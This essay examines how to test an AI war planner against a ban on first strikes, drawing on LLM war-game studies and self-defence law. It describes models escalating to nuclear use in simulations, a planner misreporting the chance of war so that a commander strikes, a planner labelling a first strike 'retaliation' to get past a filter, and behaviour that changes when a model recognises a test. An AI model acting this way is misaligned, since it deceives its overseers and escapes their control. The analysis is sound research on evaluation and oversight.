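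League and Dawson suggest that escalation in these games may depend on the objectives the game sets and not on the model's disposition. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They ran each version only a few times, and they don't know which difference from Payne's game mattered, because theirs had at least two, free moves and no set goals. They also don't name the model or report who used nuclear weapons first. It is unclear whether Red kept its new weapons in the third version. If it did, nuclear use may have required both the weapons and the objective, just as the toy planner broke its ban only after two changes.

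To settle what causes escalation, they propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of one model, varying only whether players choose from a menu and whether the game sets their goals. Each suspected cause should produce a different pattern of escalation.

| Source of escalation | Free moves, own goals | Menu, own goals | Free moves, set goals | Menu, set goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
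| The model's disposition | high | high | high | high |
| The menu | low | high | low | high |
| The set goals | low | low | high | high |
| Menu and set goals together | low | low | low | high |

The last column is high in every row, so results from a game with both a menu and set goals can't be used to distinguish the causes. Payne's game and the main experiment by Rivera and colleagues both fall in that column. So does *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partially replicated the Rivera experiment and kept its list of actions and assigned objectives. League and Dawson's runs fall in the two columns with free moves. Their result was low without set goals and high with them, as the set-goals row predicts.

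Rivera and colleagues provide some older evidence for the remaining column. As a check on their method, they removed the countries' goals but kept the menu and the history of relations between the countries, then ran this version ten times with each of three models. Average escalation did not change significantly for any model, but GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. Ten runs could easily miss a moderate effect, and the models date from 2023. Still, the result suggests that goals can drive the most extreme choices in some models, while milder escalation continues without them.

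No one appears to have published the proposed experiment yet, and filling in the table from different models and scenarios is a poor substitute. Specialists still disagree. In *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, a podcast episode released later the same month, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) discussed why models tend towards escalation. Jacquelyn Schneider had worked on the 2024 study.

### Where the pressure to escalate could come from

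A fixed menu makes an attack as easy to choose as a diplomatic message. Rivera and colleagues offered 27 actions, two of them nuclear, so a player choosing at random would pick a nuclear strike about 7 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Base, a model without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, chose one 7.1 per cent of the time in the scenario that began without a conflict. The match may be a coincidence, because the model did not choose evenly among the actions and only countries with nuclear weapons could launch nuclear strikes. But the four models that had received such training chose nuclear strikes at most 0.2 per cent of the time from the same menu, so the menu does not determine how often a model attacks.

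Payne's results also suggest that the game alone does not explain escalation. In his alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly to the threat of strategic nuclear war, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

Assigned roles are a second possible cause. Rivera and colleagues told each model that it made military and foreign-policy decisions for its country, and they described some countries as wanting more territory. Payne briefed his models as national leaders with particular temperaments, and one model cited "my role as aggressor" as a reason to press its advantage. A model that acts aggressively in such a role is following its brief, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to the advice it would give as a staff planner. The tone of a briefing can have a similar effect. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute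 over Greenland, and escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent of the total when the researchers added text that primed the models for coercion.

The rules for winning can also make attacking the best move. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a state called Alpha after nine scripted rounds of rising tension. It chooses one action on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 launches nuclear weapons, eliminates the opponent and ends the game. Launching is always the optimal move. In the toy planner's terms, the rules set the chance of winning, p₀, at 1 and the cost of war, c, at 0.

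The researchers presented the scenario as a board game because they wanted all nine of their models to take part. The design suits their question of whether the language of the prompt changes the decision, since the rules are the same in every language. But a high launch rate in such a game could simply mean that the model plays to win, so it would be weak evidence about what the model would advise a government whose population has to live with the aftermath.

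In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the writing on nuclear strategy available for training models is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains relatively little on how to end a war or accept defeat. Public statements by governments add to this skew. Deterrence depends on convincing an adversary that threats are real, so states exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and a model trained on public text learns these exaggerations without the doubts that officials express in private.

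This is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that any account of a model's reasons must be uncertain. Rivera and colleagues offered a similar hypothesis in 2024 and said it still needed testing. A simple version of the hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with the Red and Blue game, in which the two sides avoided war twice before Red received its objective. Perhaps a model learns ways of reasoning about coercion from its training text but uses them only once it has something to win.

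The last possible source of error is a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare it to weighing the same steak a hundred times with a butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Suppose a planner recommends a strike in 20 per cent of runs. The standard error is 4 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.4 after 10,000. If something in the simulation has pushed the rate up by 10 points, the extra runs do not reduce that error. Human players are biased too, but their biases differ from person to person, so averaging over many people removes some of the error.

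Many war games need an umpire to decide what happens after each move, and the umpire may bias the results. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the umpire in every simulation, whichever model played the countries. If GPT-3.5 tended to describe small incidents as grave ones, all the players would have read the same alarming news. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) isolates the umpire's influence by giving every player a fixed script, so that any change in the outcome must come from the umpire.

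A model can also repeat history instead of responding to the simulated crisis. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A war planner might likewise recommend an attack because the briefing resembles a famous surprise attack. The developer could then vary the rival's growth or the deadline, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that these parameters never matter.

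### What the Arctic exercise adds

These arguments assume that a model in a game does what its instructions lead it to do. NSI's Arctic exercise of November 2025, published in June 2026, is useful here because it tested whether a model could play a particular state credibly, and NSI described the instructions in some detail.

The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. Fifteen attachés and senior officers from 12 allied countries played NATO and had 30 minutes a turn to agree on a response by majority. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia and made one national decision in each of the five turns. Its prompt weighted each Russian institution, with the most weight on Vladimir Putin's regime. It also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.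 Afterwards the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged whether ChatGPT's behaviour was plausible.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. But it never made a nuclear threat, and the specialists found it more measured and rational than the Kremlin would be.

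NSI gives two likely reasons for the models' restraint. One is that the penalty encouraged caution, which fits the view that a game's design shapes what its players do. The other is that models trained on a broad range of text tend to give rational, consensus-style answers. But Panda and Reddie expect training text to make models more warlike. Since training text is being used to explain both restraint and escalation, it explains very little until someone can predict which will appear in a given game.

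The exercise was a single game with one model, and no human team played Russia for comparison, so the judges could say only whether the behaviour seemed Russian to them. Some participants thought the model kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on gas that Russia does not send there. Its explanations usually covered what a move achieved but not why it chose that move over others, partly because NSI had not asked it to compare alternatives. That makes it hard to trace any one decision to the penalty.

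To make the model more convincing, NSI recommends giving it a clear strategic objective and letting its appetite for risk rise sharply after a humiliation. League and Dawson also added an explicit objective just before their players used nuclear weapons. A developer who removed goals and roles to get a neutral measurement would therefore test the planner in crises less like those it will face in service.

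### Testing the planner in the game it will actually play

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as war games, because such games provide data about the models, not about how people would behave in a war. But someone testing a ban needs data about the model. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) dismissed extrapolating from Payne's results to the real world because his scenarios were extreme, with regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation. A ban on striking first, however, matters most in extreme crises, provided they could really happen.

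The main reply to the argument from game design is in the 2024 study itself, where Rivera and colleagues expect that models in military use will "similarly be given goals and historical context by their human operators". A planner in service will receive a commander's objective, and its software may well offer a fixed list of options. If the planner obeys the ban only until someone gives it an objective, the ban fails in ordinary use. League and Dawson in effect carried out a small search by hand. They changed the military balance and found no nuclear use, then changed the objective and found some. Neither they nor Rivera and colleagues report telling the players not to strike first, so their results can't show whether a ban would have held.

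The reply deals well with menus and goals, as long as the developer tests with the ones the planner will have in service. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents outside the military, takes the same approach to the rules agents work under. It recommends testing in each deployment's own setting, approving only rules that keep failures below a stated limit, and testing again whenever the model, prompt, resources or rules change. For a war planner, a new menu or a new standard form for the commander's objective would require another search.

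The reply is even stronger when the objection is about training text. The planner keeps whatever it learned from Cold War strategists when it is deployed, so a first strike recommended for that reason is a real failure of the planner. The same is true of any other bias in the planner itself, including a habit of repeating history. League and Dawson need something outside the model to detect such biases because they want to know how language models reason about strategy, but a developer testing one planner needs to know only whether its recommendations break the ban.

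But the reply does not apply to features that exist only in the test. A planner that will serve as a staff adviser should not have to play a reckless president, and a crisis should not end with a winning score when the missiles are launched, because no real war does. The test's umpire and attacker model will not be deployed with the planner, so their biases remain errors however closely the rest of the test matches real use. The loop described earlier avoids the umpire by giving the planner a single finished briefing, but if an attacker model writes that briefing, the model's slant could appear in every crisis. The planner may also behave differently because it recognises a test, and copying the menus and goals does not prevent this.

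Developers can check for many of these errors after the search finds a violation. They can rerun the crisis with the planner as an adviser instead of a leader, or with a briefing by a different writer, while keeping the facts and the commander's objective the same. If the planner no longer recommends attacking, the test probably caused the recommendation. If the planner still recommends attacking after those changes but stops when they remove the objective, it has still broken the ban under conditions it will face in service. Developers could then reword the objective, which takes much less work than retraining the planner, but the fix would work only while every commander used the safe wording.

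## The case for keeping the ban outside the planner

A fix that works only while every commander uses the safe wording is a poor safeguard against starting a war. Some people would say the same of any safeguard that depends on what the planner tends to recommend, however many test crises the planner has passed. On this view, the ban should be enforced outside the planner. A person should decide whether to attack, the law should forbid that person from handing the decision to software, and the software around the planner should leave first strikes out of the options it can recommend. No single source used here contains this whole argument for a first-strike ban. Its parts come from research on military decision aids, arms-control advocates and government statements.

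### Why a clean record may not be enough

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI decision aid needs a clearly defined set of tasks, because a narrow tool is easier to test and harder to misuse. One example is a tool that uses an image to work out which areas a sniper could see from a given spot. At the other extreme, some language-model products are offered for identifying enemy units, analysing intelligence, drafting courses of action and sending commands to drones. If nobody has specified which of these tasks the developers tested, operators will probably use the system for untested ones.

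Even a planner that only drafts courses of action has trouble meeting their standard, because AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike the ones they trained on. In 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail when the pandemic changed people's habits. A crisis grave enough to make a first strike tempting will probably be unusual too, and there are few past cases to learn from. Probasco and colleagues put the number of recorded uprisings at hundreds at most, and wars between nuclear powers are far rarer.

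They also want extra scrutiny for any tool that predicts what people will do. The toy planner's choice depends on two such predictions, the chance that war comes later (q) and the chance of winning it (p₁). A planner with a very strong aversion to striking first could therefore still mislead its user if its forecasts are wrong.

Recent tests also give this view some support. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 151 expert-written nuclear policy scenarios, running every prompt five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the prompts about escalation. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers add that a deployed model, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the versions they tested.

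A tester can measure instability by running each crisis many more times, so instability alone doesn't prove that testing is futile. Actual nuclear use also stayed below 2 per cent of the escalation answers for every model. Predicting how a planner would act in a real crisis of a different kind is harder, because extra runs of invented crises provide little evidence about it.

### What governments have promised

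Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Jensen and colleagues base this count on the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The table lists the main commitments quoted in the fact sheet, along with American law and policy.

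| Commitment | What humans must control | Does it reach conventional first strikes? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, joint paper (August 2022) | actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | no |
| US and China, leaders' statement (November 2024) | the decision to use nuclear weapons | no |
| Russia, comment to the UN (December 2024) | weapons and equipment that use AI; humans answer for the use of force | yes, in general terms |
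| US law, Section 1638 (fiscal year 2025) | execution of the president's nuclear decisions | no |
| China, white paper (November 2025) | all "relevant" weapons systems | yes, in general terms |
| India, statement in Geneva (February 2026) | decisions about nuclear weapons | no |
| Pakistan, statement to the UN | decisions to use nuclear weapons | no |
| Russia, report on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (2026) | a decisive human role in the nuclear field | no |
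| US Directive 3000.09 (updated 2023) | use of force by autonomous weapons | yes, but for weapons, not for planning advice |

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the broader risks of military AI, but the fact sheet does not quote them making a similar promise about conventional attacks.

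None of these commitments forbids a first strike. A president who reads a planner's recommendation, agrees with it and orders a nuclear attack has kept a human in control. China does have a separate policy of not using nuclear weapons first. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of models' answers, a quarter of those written for China cited this policy.

The American, British and French wording of 2022 comes closest to covering advice, because it requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing it. The Trump administration kept "informing" in its report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026. A planner that drafts a president's nuclear options plausibly falls under that wording, though a government could claim to comply by having an officer approve the draft. Congress chose narrower language, which covers what happens after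 the president decides. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* sets out a policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for a person to act before the president's nuclear decisions take effect. The Arms Control Association says that states have no agreed definitions of these principles and are not discussing how to enforce them.

For conventional force, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this phrase still lacks a clear definition. A planner that only writes recommendations is not a weapon, so the directive probably doesn't govern what the planner may propose.

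A Senate committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also require the department to design AI systems so that commanders keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. As of mid-November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Even the Senate draft would allow a planner to recommend a conventional first strike for a human to order.

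Rules outside the planner can also change quickly. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June, Donald Trump told the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Training a planner never to recommend striking first might also conflict with the "any lawful use" policy, since some governments and lawyers regard a strike against an imminent attack as lawful. A ban therefore depends on a government that wants to keep it, whether the ban is inside or outside the planner.

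### Taking the option away

Removing a first strike from the planner's options differs from penalising it, although the two can produce the same answers in a test. Giving the toy planner a third option, mobilising its forces, shows the difference. If the planner waits, the chance of war is 0.6 and the chance of winning that war is 0.1. Mobilising raises the chance of winning to 0.5, but it also alarms the rival, which raises the chance of war to 0.8. The ban is again a penalty of k = 0.3, and the other values are unchanged (p₀ = 0.7, c = 0.2, s = 0.6).

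| Crisis | Strike, after penalty | Mobilise | Wait | Penalised planner | Planner with no strike option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ally in danger (a = 0) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 | mobilise | mobilise |
| Ally in danger (a = 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.06 | strike | mobilise |

The two planners differ only in the second crisis, where the loss from delay outweighs the penalty and the penalised planner strikes first. The other planner has no first-strike option, so it can't recommend one however high the stakes, provided that none of its remaining options is a first strike under another name. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone having found such a crisis beforehand.

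But if a developer removes the option to strike first, the planner recommends its next choice. In both rows that choice is to mobilise, which obeys the ban but raises the chance of war from 60 to 80 per cent. The developer still needs to find out what the planner recommends instead.

Military exercises already have players choose from a fixed list of actions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran crisis games in 2023 in which players began by choosing three responses from a list of 24 approved ones. The list had six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. A developer could give a planner a similar list that leaves out every first strike.

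A list of options that is too short may exclude restrained advice along with the first strike. Jensen and colleagues reran some of their multiple-choice prompts with an extra option, "None of the above". Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and in 28 of 72 answers about other nuclear questions. In those answers, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, for example by backing diplomacy with pressure. All 14 answers on arms control that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation. If the developer lets the planner write its own options instead of choosing from a list, the ban depends on the filter.

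The ban also has to allow for retaliation. Armed forces will want the planner to consider attacks once the enemy has struck, so a person or a sensor must lift the ban at that point. If a sensor does it, a false alarm, such as the seagull on radar in Schelling's example, could lift the ban before the enemy has attacked and might start a war. Supporters of outside limits would rather have an officer do it. Probasco and colleagues recommend something similar for decision aids in general: commanders should set criteria for their use and be ready to restrict or withdraw them as conditions change. They compare this to the way commanders already adjust rules of engagement and decide which weapons operators may activate.

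### Advice that never mentions a strike

A planner that cannot choose a first strike can still lead a commander to order one. One example is a crisis in which a later war would be hard to win (p₁ = 0.1), no ally is in danger, and the true chance of such a war is 10 per cent. A commander who knows this and is not bound by a ban himself values waiting at 0.53 and striking at 0.5, so he waits. If the planner reports the chance as 30 per cent, waiting appears to be worth only 0.39, so he strikes. The planner has recommended nothing forbidden, and a judge who reads only its recommendations would not find that it broke the ban.

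This is one reason Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in the association's newsletter *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). The newsletter also quotes John Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warning that AI which merges many data sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders.

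A human check on the planner is weaker if people readily accept its advice. Probasco and colleagues describe automation bias, a well-documented tendency for untrained users to assume that an automated system is right even when their own judgement disagrees. Language models may make this worse because they can generate plausible reasons for a recommendation that do not reflect how they reached it. Research by Bansal and others, which Probasco and colleagues cite, found that explanations of this kind can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Asking the planner to justify its advice could therefore weaken the human check.

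Israel's use of the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel is a wartime example of human review becoming weaker. According to press reports, staff reviewed the systems' output extensively before October 2023. The policy then changed, and one source said, "We didn't go through them one by one". The example concerns target selection in a war already under way, and it seems to show an organisation choosing to check less rather than individual officers trusting the machine too much. Either way, people may stop following a rule that keeps a human in the loop when they are under pressure to act quickly.

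The CSIS games provide more reassuring evidence, though it is indirect. Their 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. As the crisis began, they looked for ways to calm it without appearing weak, and most combined several kinds of response. CSIS concluded that no senior leader is likely to cede all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, and that the greater risk is in how people interact with one. But the games varied only what players knew about the rival's AI, and did not test whether players would follow a machine's recommendation.

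None of this evidence measures how often an officer with ten minutes to decide would accept a machine's case for attacking. An experiment could measure this by giving experienced officers the same crisis with either an accurate or an inflated assessment, and either ten minutes or several hours to respond.

Even with such a rate, treating the officer as an independent safeguard would be a mistake. The officer often reads the same intelligence as the planner, or a summary the planner wrote, so a false report that misleads one may well mislead the other. If a planner wrongly favours attack in 1 per cent of crises and officers accept 10 per cent of bad recommendations in general, independent errors would produce one failure in a thousand crises. Shared errors make the rate higher, up to one in a hundred if officers accept the advice every time the planner goes wrong.

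### Testing in order to set limits

Because of these weaknesses, supporters of outside limits still have a reason to test the planner. They can restrict it if it breaks the ban, even though they wouldn't trust it on the strength of a clean record. If a search finds that the planner recommends attacking whenever an ally is about to fall, the commander can switch it off in such crises or limit it to supply and transport. The search should also cover the planner's estimates, for instance by looking for briefings in which a single doubtful report sharply raises the stated chance of war.

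Some of what this requires already exists or has been proposed. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Senate's draft for 2027 would have the Pentagon's testing office test covered systems in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, and would create a record of failures and near misses. But Liang notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

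It may be hard to stop people from reading a good test result as permission. Army Cyber Command already gives its agents more autonomy as they prove themselves, which makes sense when an operator can notice a mistake and undo it, but a first strike can't be undone. Still, a commander who lets a planner draft any options is relying on it to some extent, and a clean test record is surely better evidence for doing so than no record. Supporters of an outside ban can accept this for ordinary planning and still refuse to let any test result justify returning a first strike to the planner's options.

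People also have to be able to apply the limits in the middle of a crisis. An officer can follow an instruction to switch the planner off when an ally comes under threat, but not one that depends on the rival's true chance of winning next year, because he would probably have to get that figure from the planner.

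## Which recommendations count as breaking the ban

The judge in an automatic search needs a usable rule as much as the officer does. Someone who reads a dozen answers can settle the doubtful ones as they come up, but the judge has to apply the rule thousands of times. If the rule is vague, the search will favour crises where the definition is loosest or the judge is easiest to fool, and the developer will end up with many arguable cases and few clear failures.

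First strikes are harder to define than most things developers forbid. A judge can identify an insult by reading the answer alone, but to identify a first strike, the judge must also know what happened earlier in the crisis. "Bomb the airfield at dawn" is a first strike if the other state has not attacked, but a counterattack if it invaded the day before. States also disagree about who attacked first and how imminent an attack must be before they may act against it.

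### What the law allows before an attack

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with few exceptions. The main one is Article 51, which preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, a state must wait until the attack comes. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, took this view after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. According to the Mail & Guardian, he said that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence, the use of force to stop an attack that has not yet begun.

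The United States, Britain and many other states accept a right to act sooner. They argue that the word "inherent" preserved an older customary right, which lawyers usually trace to the Caroline, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in British Canada. In 1837 militiamen crossed the border and burned it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation".

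Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a defence of the attack, quotes Webster's standard but argues that imminence no longer depends only on time. It cites a 2016 US government report that also weighs the probability of the attack, its likely scale and the chance of a better opportunity later. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, also rejected a test based strictly on time.

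In a 2017 speech explaining Britain's position, UK Attorney General Jeremy Wright also started from the Caroline. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"—Part II* criticizes him for leaving a basic point unclear, namely whether the right to self-defence depends on how soon the attack will come or on how soon the defender must act. A defender may have to act weeks before the attack would come.

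In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), the law professor Michael Schmitt bases his test for a lawful first strike on how soon the defender must act. The enemy must be able to attack and have irrevocably committed itself to doing so, and the defender must have reached its last chance to protect itself effectively. If any condition fails, the strike is preventive and has no legal basis unless the Security Council authorises it.

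Schmitt applied the test to Israel's attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The attack failed the older test, which is based on timing, but under his own he found respectable arguments on both sides. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence had assessed in March that it was not building one. Further talks were also due two days after the attack, which suggests that the last chance had not passed. But Iran could have hidden a finished weapon underground, beyond Israel's reach. Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, considered the attack almost certainly illegal. According to Middle East Eye, he wrote that most of his colleagues find preventive self-defence "legally untenable".

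If specialists disagree this much about a real strike, a judge with a two-page briefing will often struggle too. Schmitt also thinks a state deserves more leeway when the threat is existential. As a rule for a planner, this would have the same weakness as the penalty k in the toy model. If the required certainty falls as the stakes rise, a briefing can describe stakes high enough that the rule permits the strike.

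### One crisis under three rules

A developer can write the ban in several ways. An absolute ban, the plain form used so far, rules out every first strike. A ban on only preventive strikes leaves the planner free to recommend preemptive ones. A nuclear no-first-use pledge instead restricts the weapon. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. A planner that follows only such a pledge could recommend a surprise attack with conventional missiles but not a nuclear reply to a conventional invasion, although the other two bans would allow that reply.

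Suppose a sensor indicates that a rival is fuelling its missiles for a launch, and the planner recommends destroying them on the ground with conventional weapons. This recommendation breaks the absolute ban, however reliable the sensor, because the rival has not fired. It does not break the no-first-use pledge, but it would if the planner recommended nuclear weapons. Only the ban on preventive strikes requires the judge to examine the warning.

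How sure a state can be after the warning depends on how rare launches are. Suppose the chance that the rival is preparing to launch was 2 per cent before the report. The sensor detects 90 per cent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where there are none. One report then raises the chance to only 27 per cent. A second report, from an independent sensor of the same quality, raises it to 87 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent. But if all three reports come from the same satellite image, the chance stays at about 27 per cent. The law sets no figure for how sure a state must be. The table below uses 90 per cent for Schmitt's phrase, an attack that was "almost certainly going to occur".

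| Chance of a launch | Expected launch | Last chance to stop it | Absolute ban | Preventive strikes banned, by time to the attack | Preventive strikes banned, by last chance to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | in 20 minutes | in 10 minutes | break | break | break |
| 99% | in 20 minutes | in 10 minutes | break | no break | no break |
| 99% | in 3 weeks | in 10 minutes | break | break | no break |
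| 99% | in 3 weeks | in 2 weeks | break | break | break |

In the third row, the rival is about to move its missiles into deep tunnels, where nobody can hit them. The planner's answer breaks the ban under one reading of imminence but not under the other. Clearing it under the more permissive reading may be too generous, because Schmitt requires the attacker to be past changing its mind, which is hard to believe when the attack is planned for three weeks away. In the last row, the planner's side still has two weeks for diplomacy.

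If the developer has defined an attack as beginning at launch rather than at impact, a rival whose missiles are already in the air has attacked, and the bans on first strikes no longer apply. The no-first-use pledge might still apply, because radar cannot show whether the warheads are nuclear.

An ally's actions can add a second uncertainty. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued in March 2026 that Iran had posed an imminent threat because Israel was about to attack it and Iran would respond by hitting American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* objects that this argument relies on two predictions. If Israel is 90 per cent likely to attack, and Iran is then 90 per cent likely to hit the Americans, the chance of both is 81 per cent. That is below the table's threshold, although each prediction alone meets it.

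The article's stronger objection is that the United States had planned the attack with Israel for months. A state can't claim self-defence against the response to an attack it takes part in. A judge should therefore check whether the planner's own side, or an ally it could restrain, would provoke the attack that the recommended strike is meant to prevent.

The absolute ban is the easiest to judge because it depends only on whether the target has attacked, but it rules out some strikes that many governments consider lawful. The ban on preventive strikes allows those, but the verdict then depends on probabilities that the planner may get wrong. If the briefing supports a 27 per cent chance of a launch and the planner calls the launch certain, the judge must use the briefing's estimate.

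### Advice that is hard to classify

With cyberattacks, the judge has to decide both whether a recommended operation is an armed attack and whether a rival's earlier one lifts the ban. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming and training a hostile group was a use of force, but that not every use of force is an armed attack that permits a military response. The United States does not make this distinction, as the Duke University post explains. A workable rule is to classify operations by their physical effects. An operation that wrecks machinery, as the Stuxnet program did to Iranian centrifuges, would count as an attack, and one that copies files would not. The developer would have to decide in advance how to classify cases in between, such as shutting down a power grid for an hour.

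A navy can begin a blockade without firing a shot, but the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports. A developer who follows that definition will count a recommended blockade as breaking the ban. A developer who counts only the use of weapons should still check whether the planner recommends using them against ships that refuse to stop.

A filter designed to catch attacks on the rival may miss the seizure of an ally's territory "to protect it". Governments also describe invasions as protection. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed to be acting in collective self-defence of the Donetsk and Luhansk republics, according to Dawn's *The use of force and international law* (2025). The judge can check whether the ally's government invited the troops. If it did not, the seizure is an armed attack on a state that has not attacked, whatever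 the motive.

Planners may also give conditional advice, such as "strike if they mobilise". This does not call for an immediate attack, but anyone who followed it would strike first once the other side mobilised, since mobilising is not an attack. The judge can assume the condition has been met and then assess the strike. "Strike if they fire on us" breaks neither ban. "Strike if they mobilise" breaks the absolute ban and usually the ban on preventive strikes. "Strike if three independent sensors detect launch preparations" breaks the absolute ban but may not break the ban on preventive strikes.

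Developers may want to report conditional breaks separately from immediate ones, because an officer has more time to reject a conditional recommendation. But a conditional break could do more harm than an immediate one if someone copies its condition into a standing order.

### Calling a first strike retaliation

A developer can remove first strikes from the planner's list of options but has to keep retaliation. A planner that tends to recommend attacks can then choose "retaliate" in a crisis where nobody has attacked, and software that checks only the label will pass the recommendation on to the officer.

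Governments make similar claims about their own wars. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) to the Security Council, the United States described the attack it had launched on Iran on 28 February as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict". Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, also argued that the bombing continued an existing conflict, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026). He made this argument days before a deadline for the administration to get Congress's approval for the war.

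Whether a strike is described as starting a war or as part of an existing one can change the legal verdict. Lawyers writing in Just Security judged that Israel's June 2025 attack failed the test of imminence but was part of a war already under way. Some experts hold that a state already at war need not show again that an attack is imminent before each new strike. Schmitt agrees that Israel and Iran were already at war, but would require a new justification when the fighting changes character after a lull. Under another doctrine, a series of small incidents can add up to an armed attack. A planner trained on such arguments could probably describe many first strikes as retaliation, especially if its briefing includes decades of border clashes and proxy attacks.

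To catch this, the judge has to compare the recommendation with a record of who attacked whom, when and on what scale. By default, the judge can treat any attack as a first strike unless the record shows a recent attack by the target, where "recent" might mean within 30 days and with no ceasefire since. International law similarly places the burden on a state using force in self-defence to justify it to the Security Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Any time limit is arbitrary, but the developer can set it before the search and check whether a different limit changes the results. The record should include scale because otherwise the planner could bomb the capital in response to one shot at a border post without the judge counting it as a first strike.

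### Turning the rule into scores

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measures whether models follow a different part of the law. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 simulated air conflicts, in which six imaginary countries chose from a list of 30 actions over 14 turns. Drinkall had sorted the possible strikes beforehand into those on military targets, purely civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as bridges, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilian targets, so the number of strikes on purely civilian targets shows how often a model breaks this rule.

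LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. The share of simulations with at least one such strike ranged from a sixth for Gemini-2.5 to two-thirds for LLaMA-3.1. This share is more useful for judging a ban on striking first, because a single first strike is enough to start a war. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a judge who scored only the opening of a crisis could miss the worst advice.

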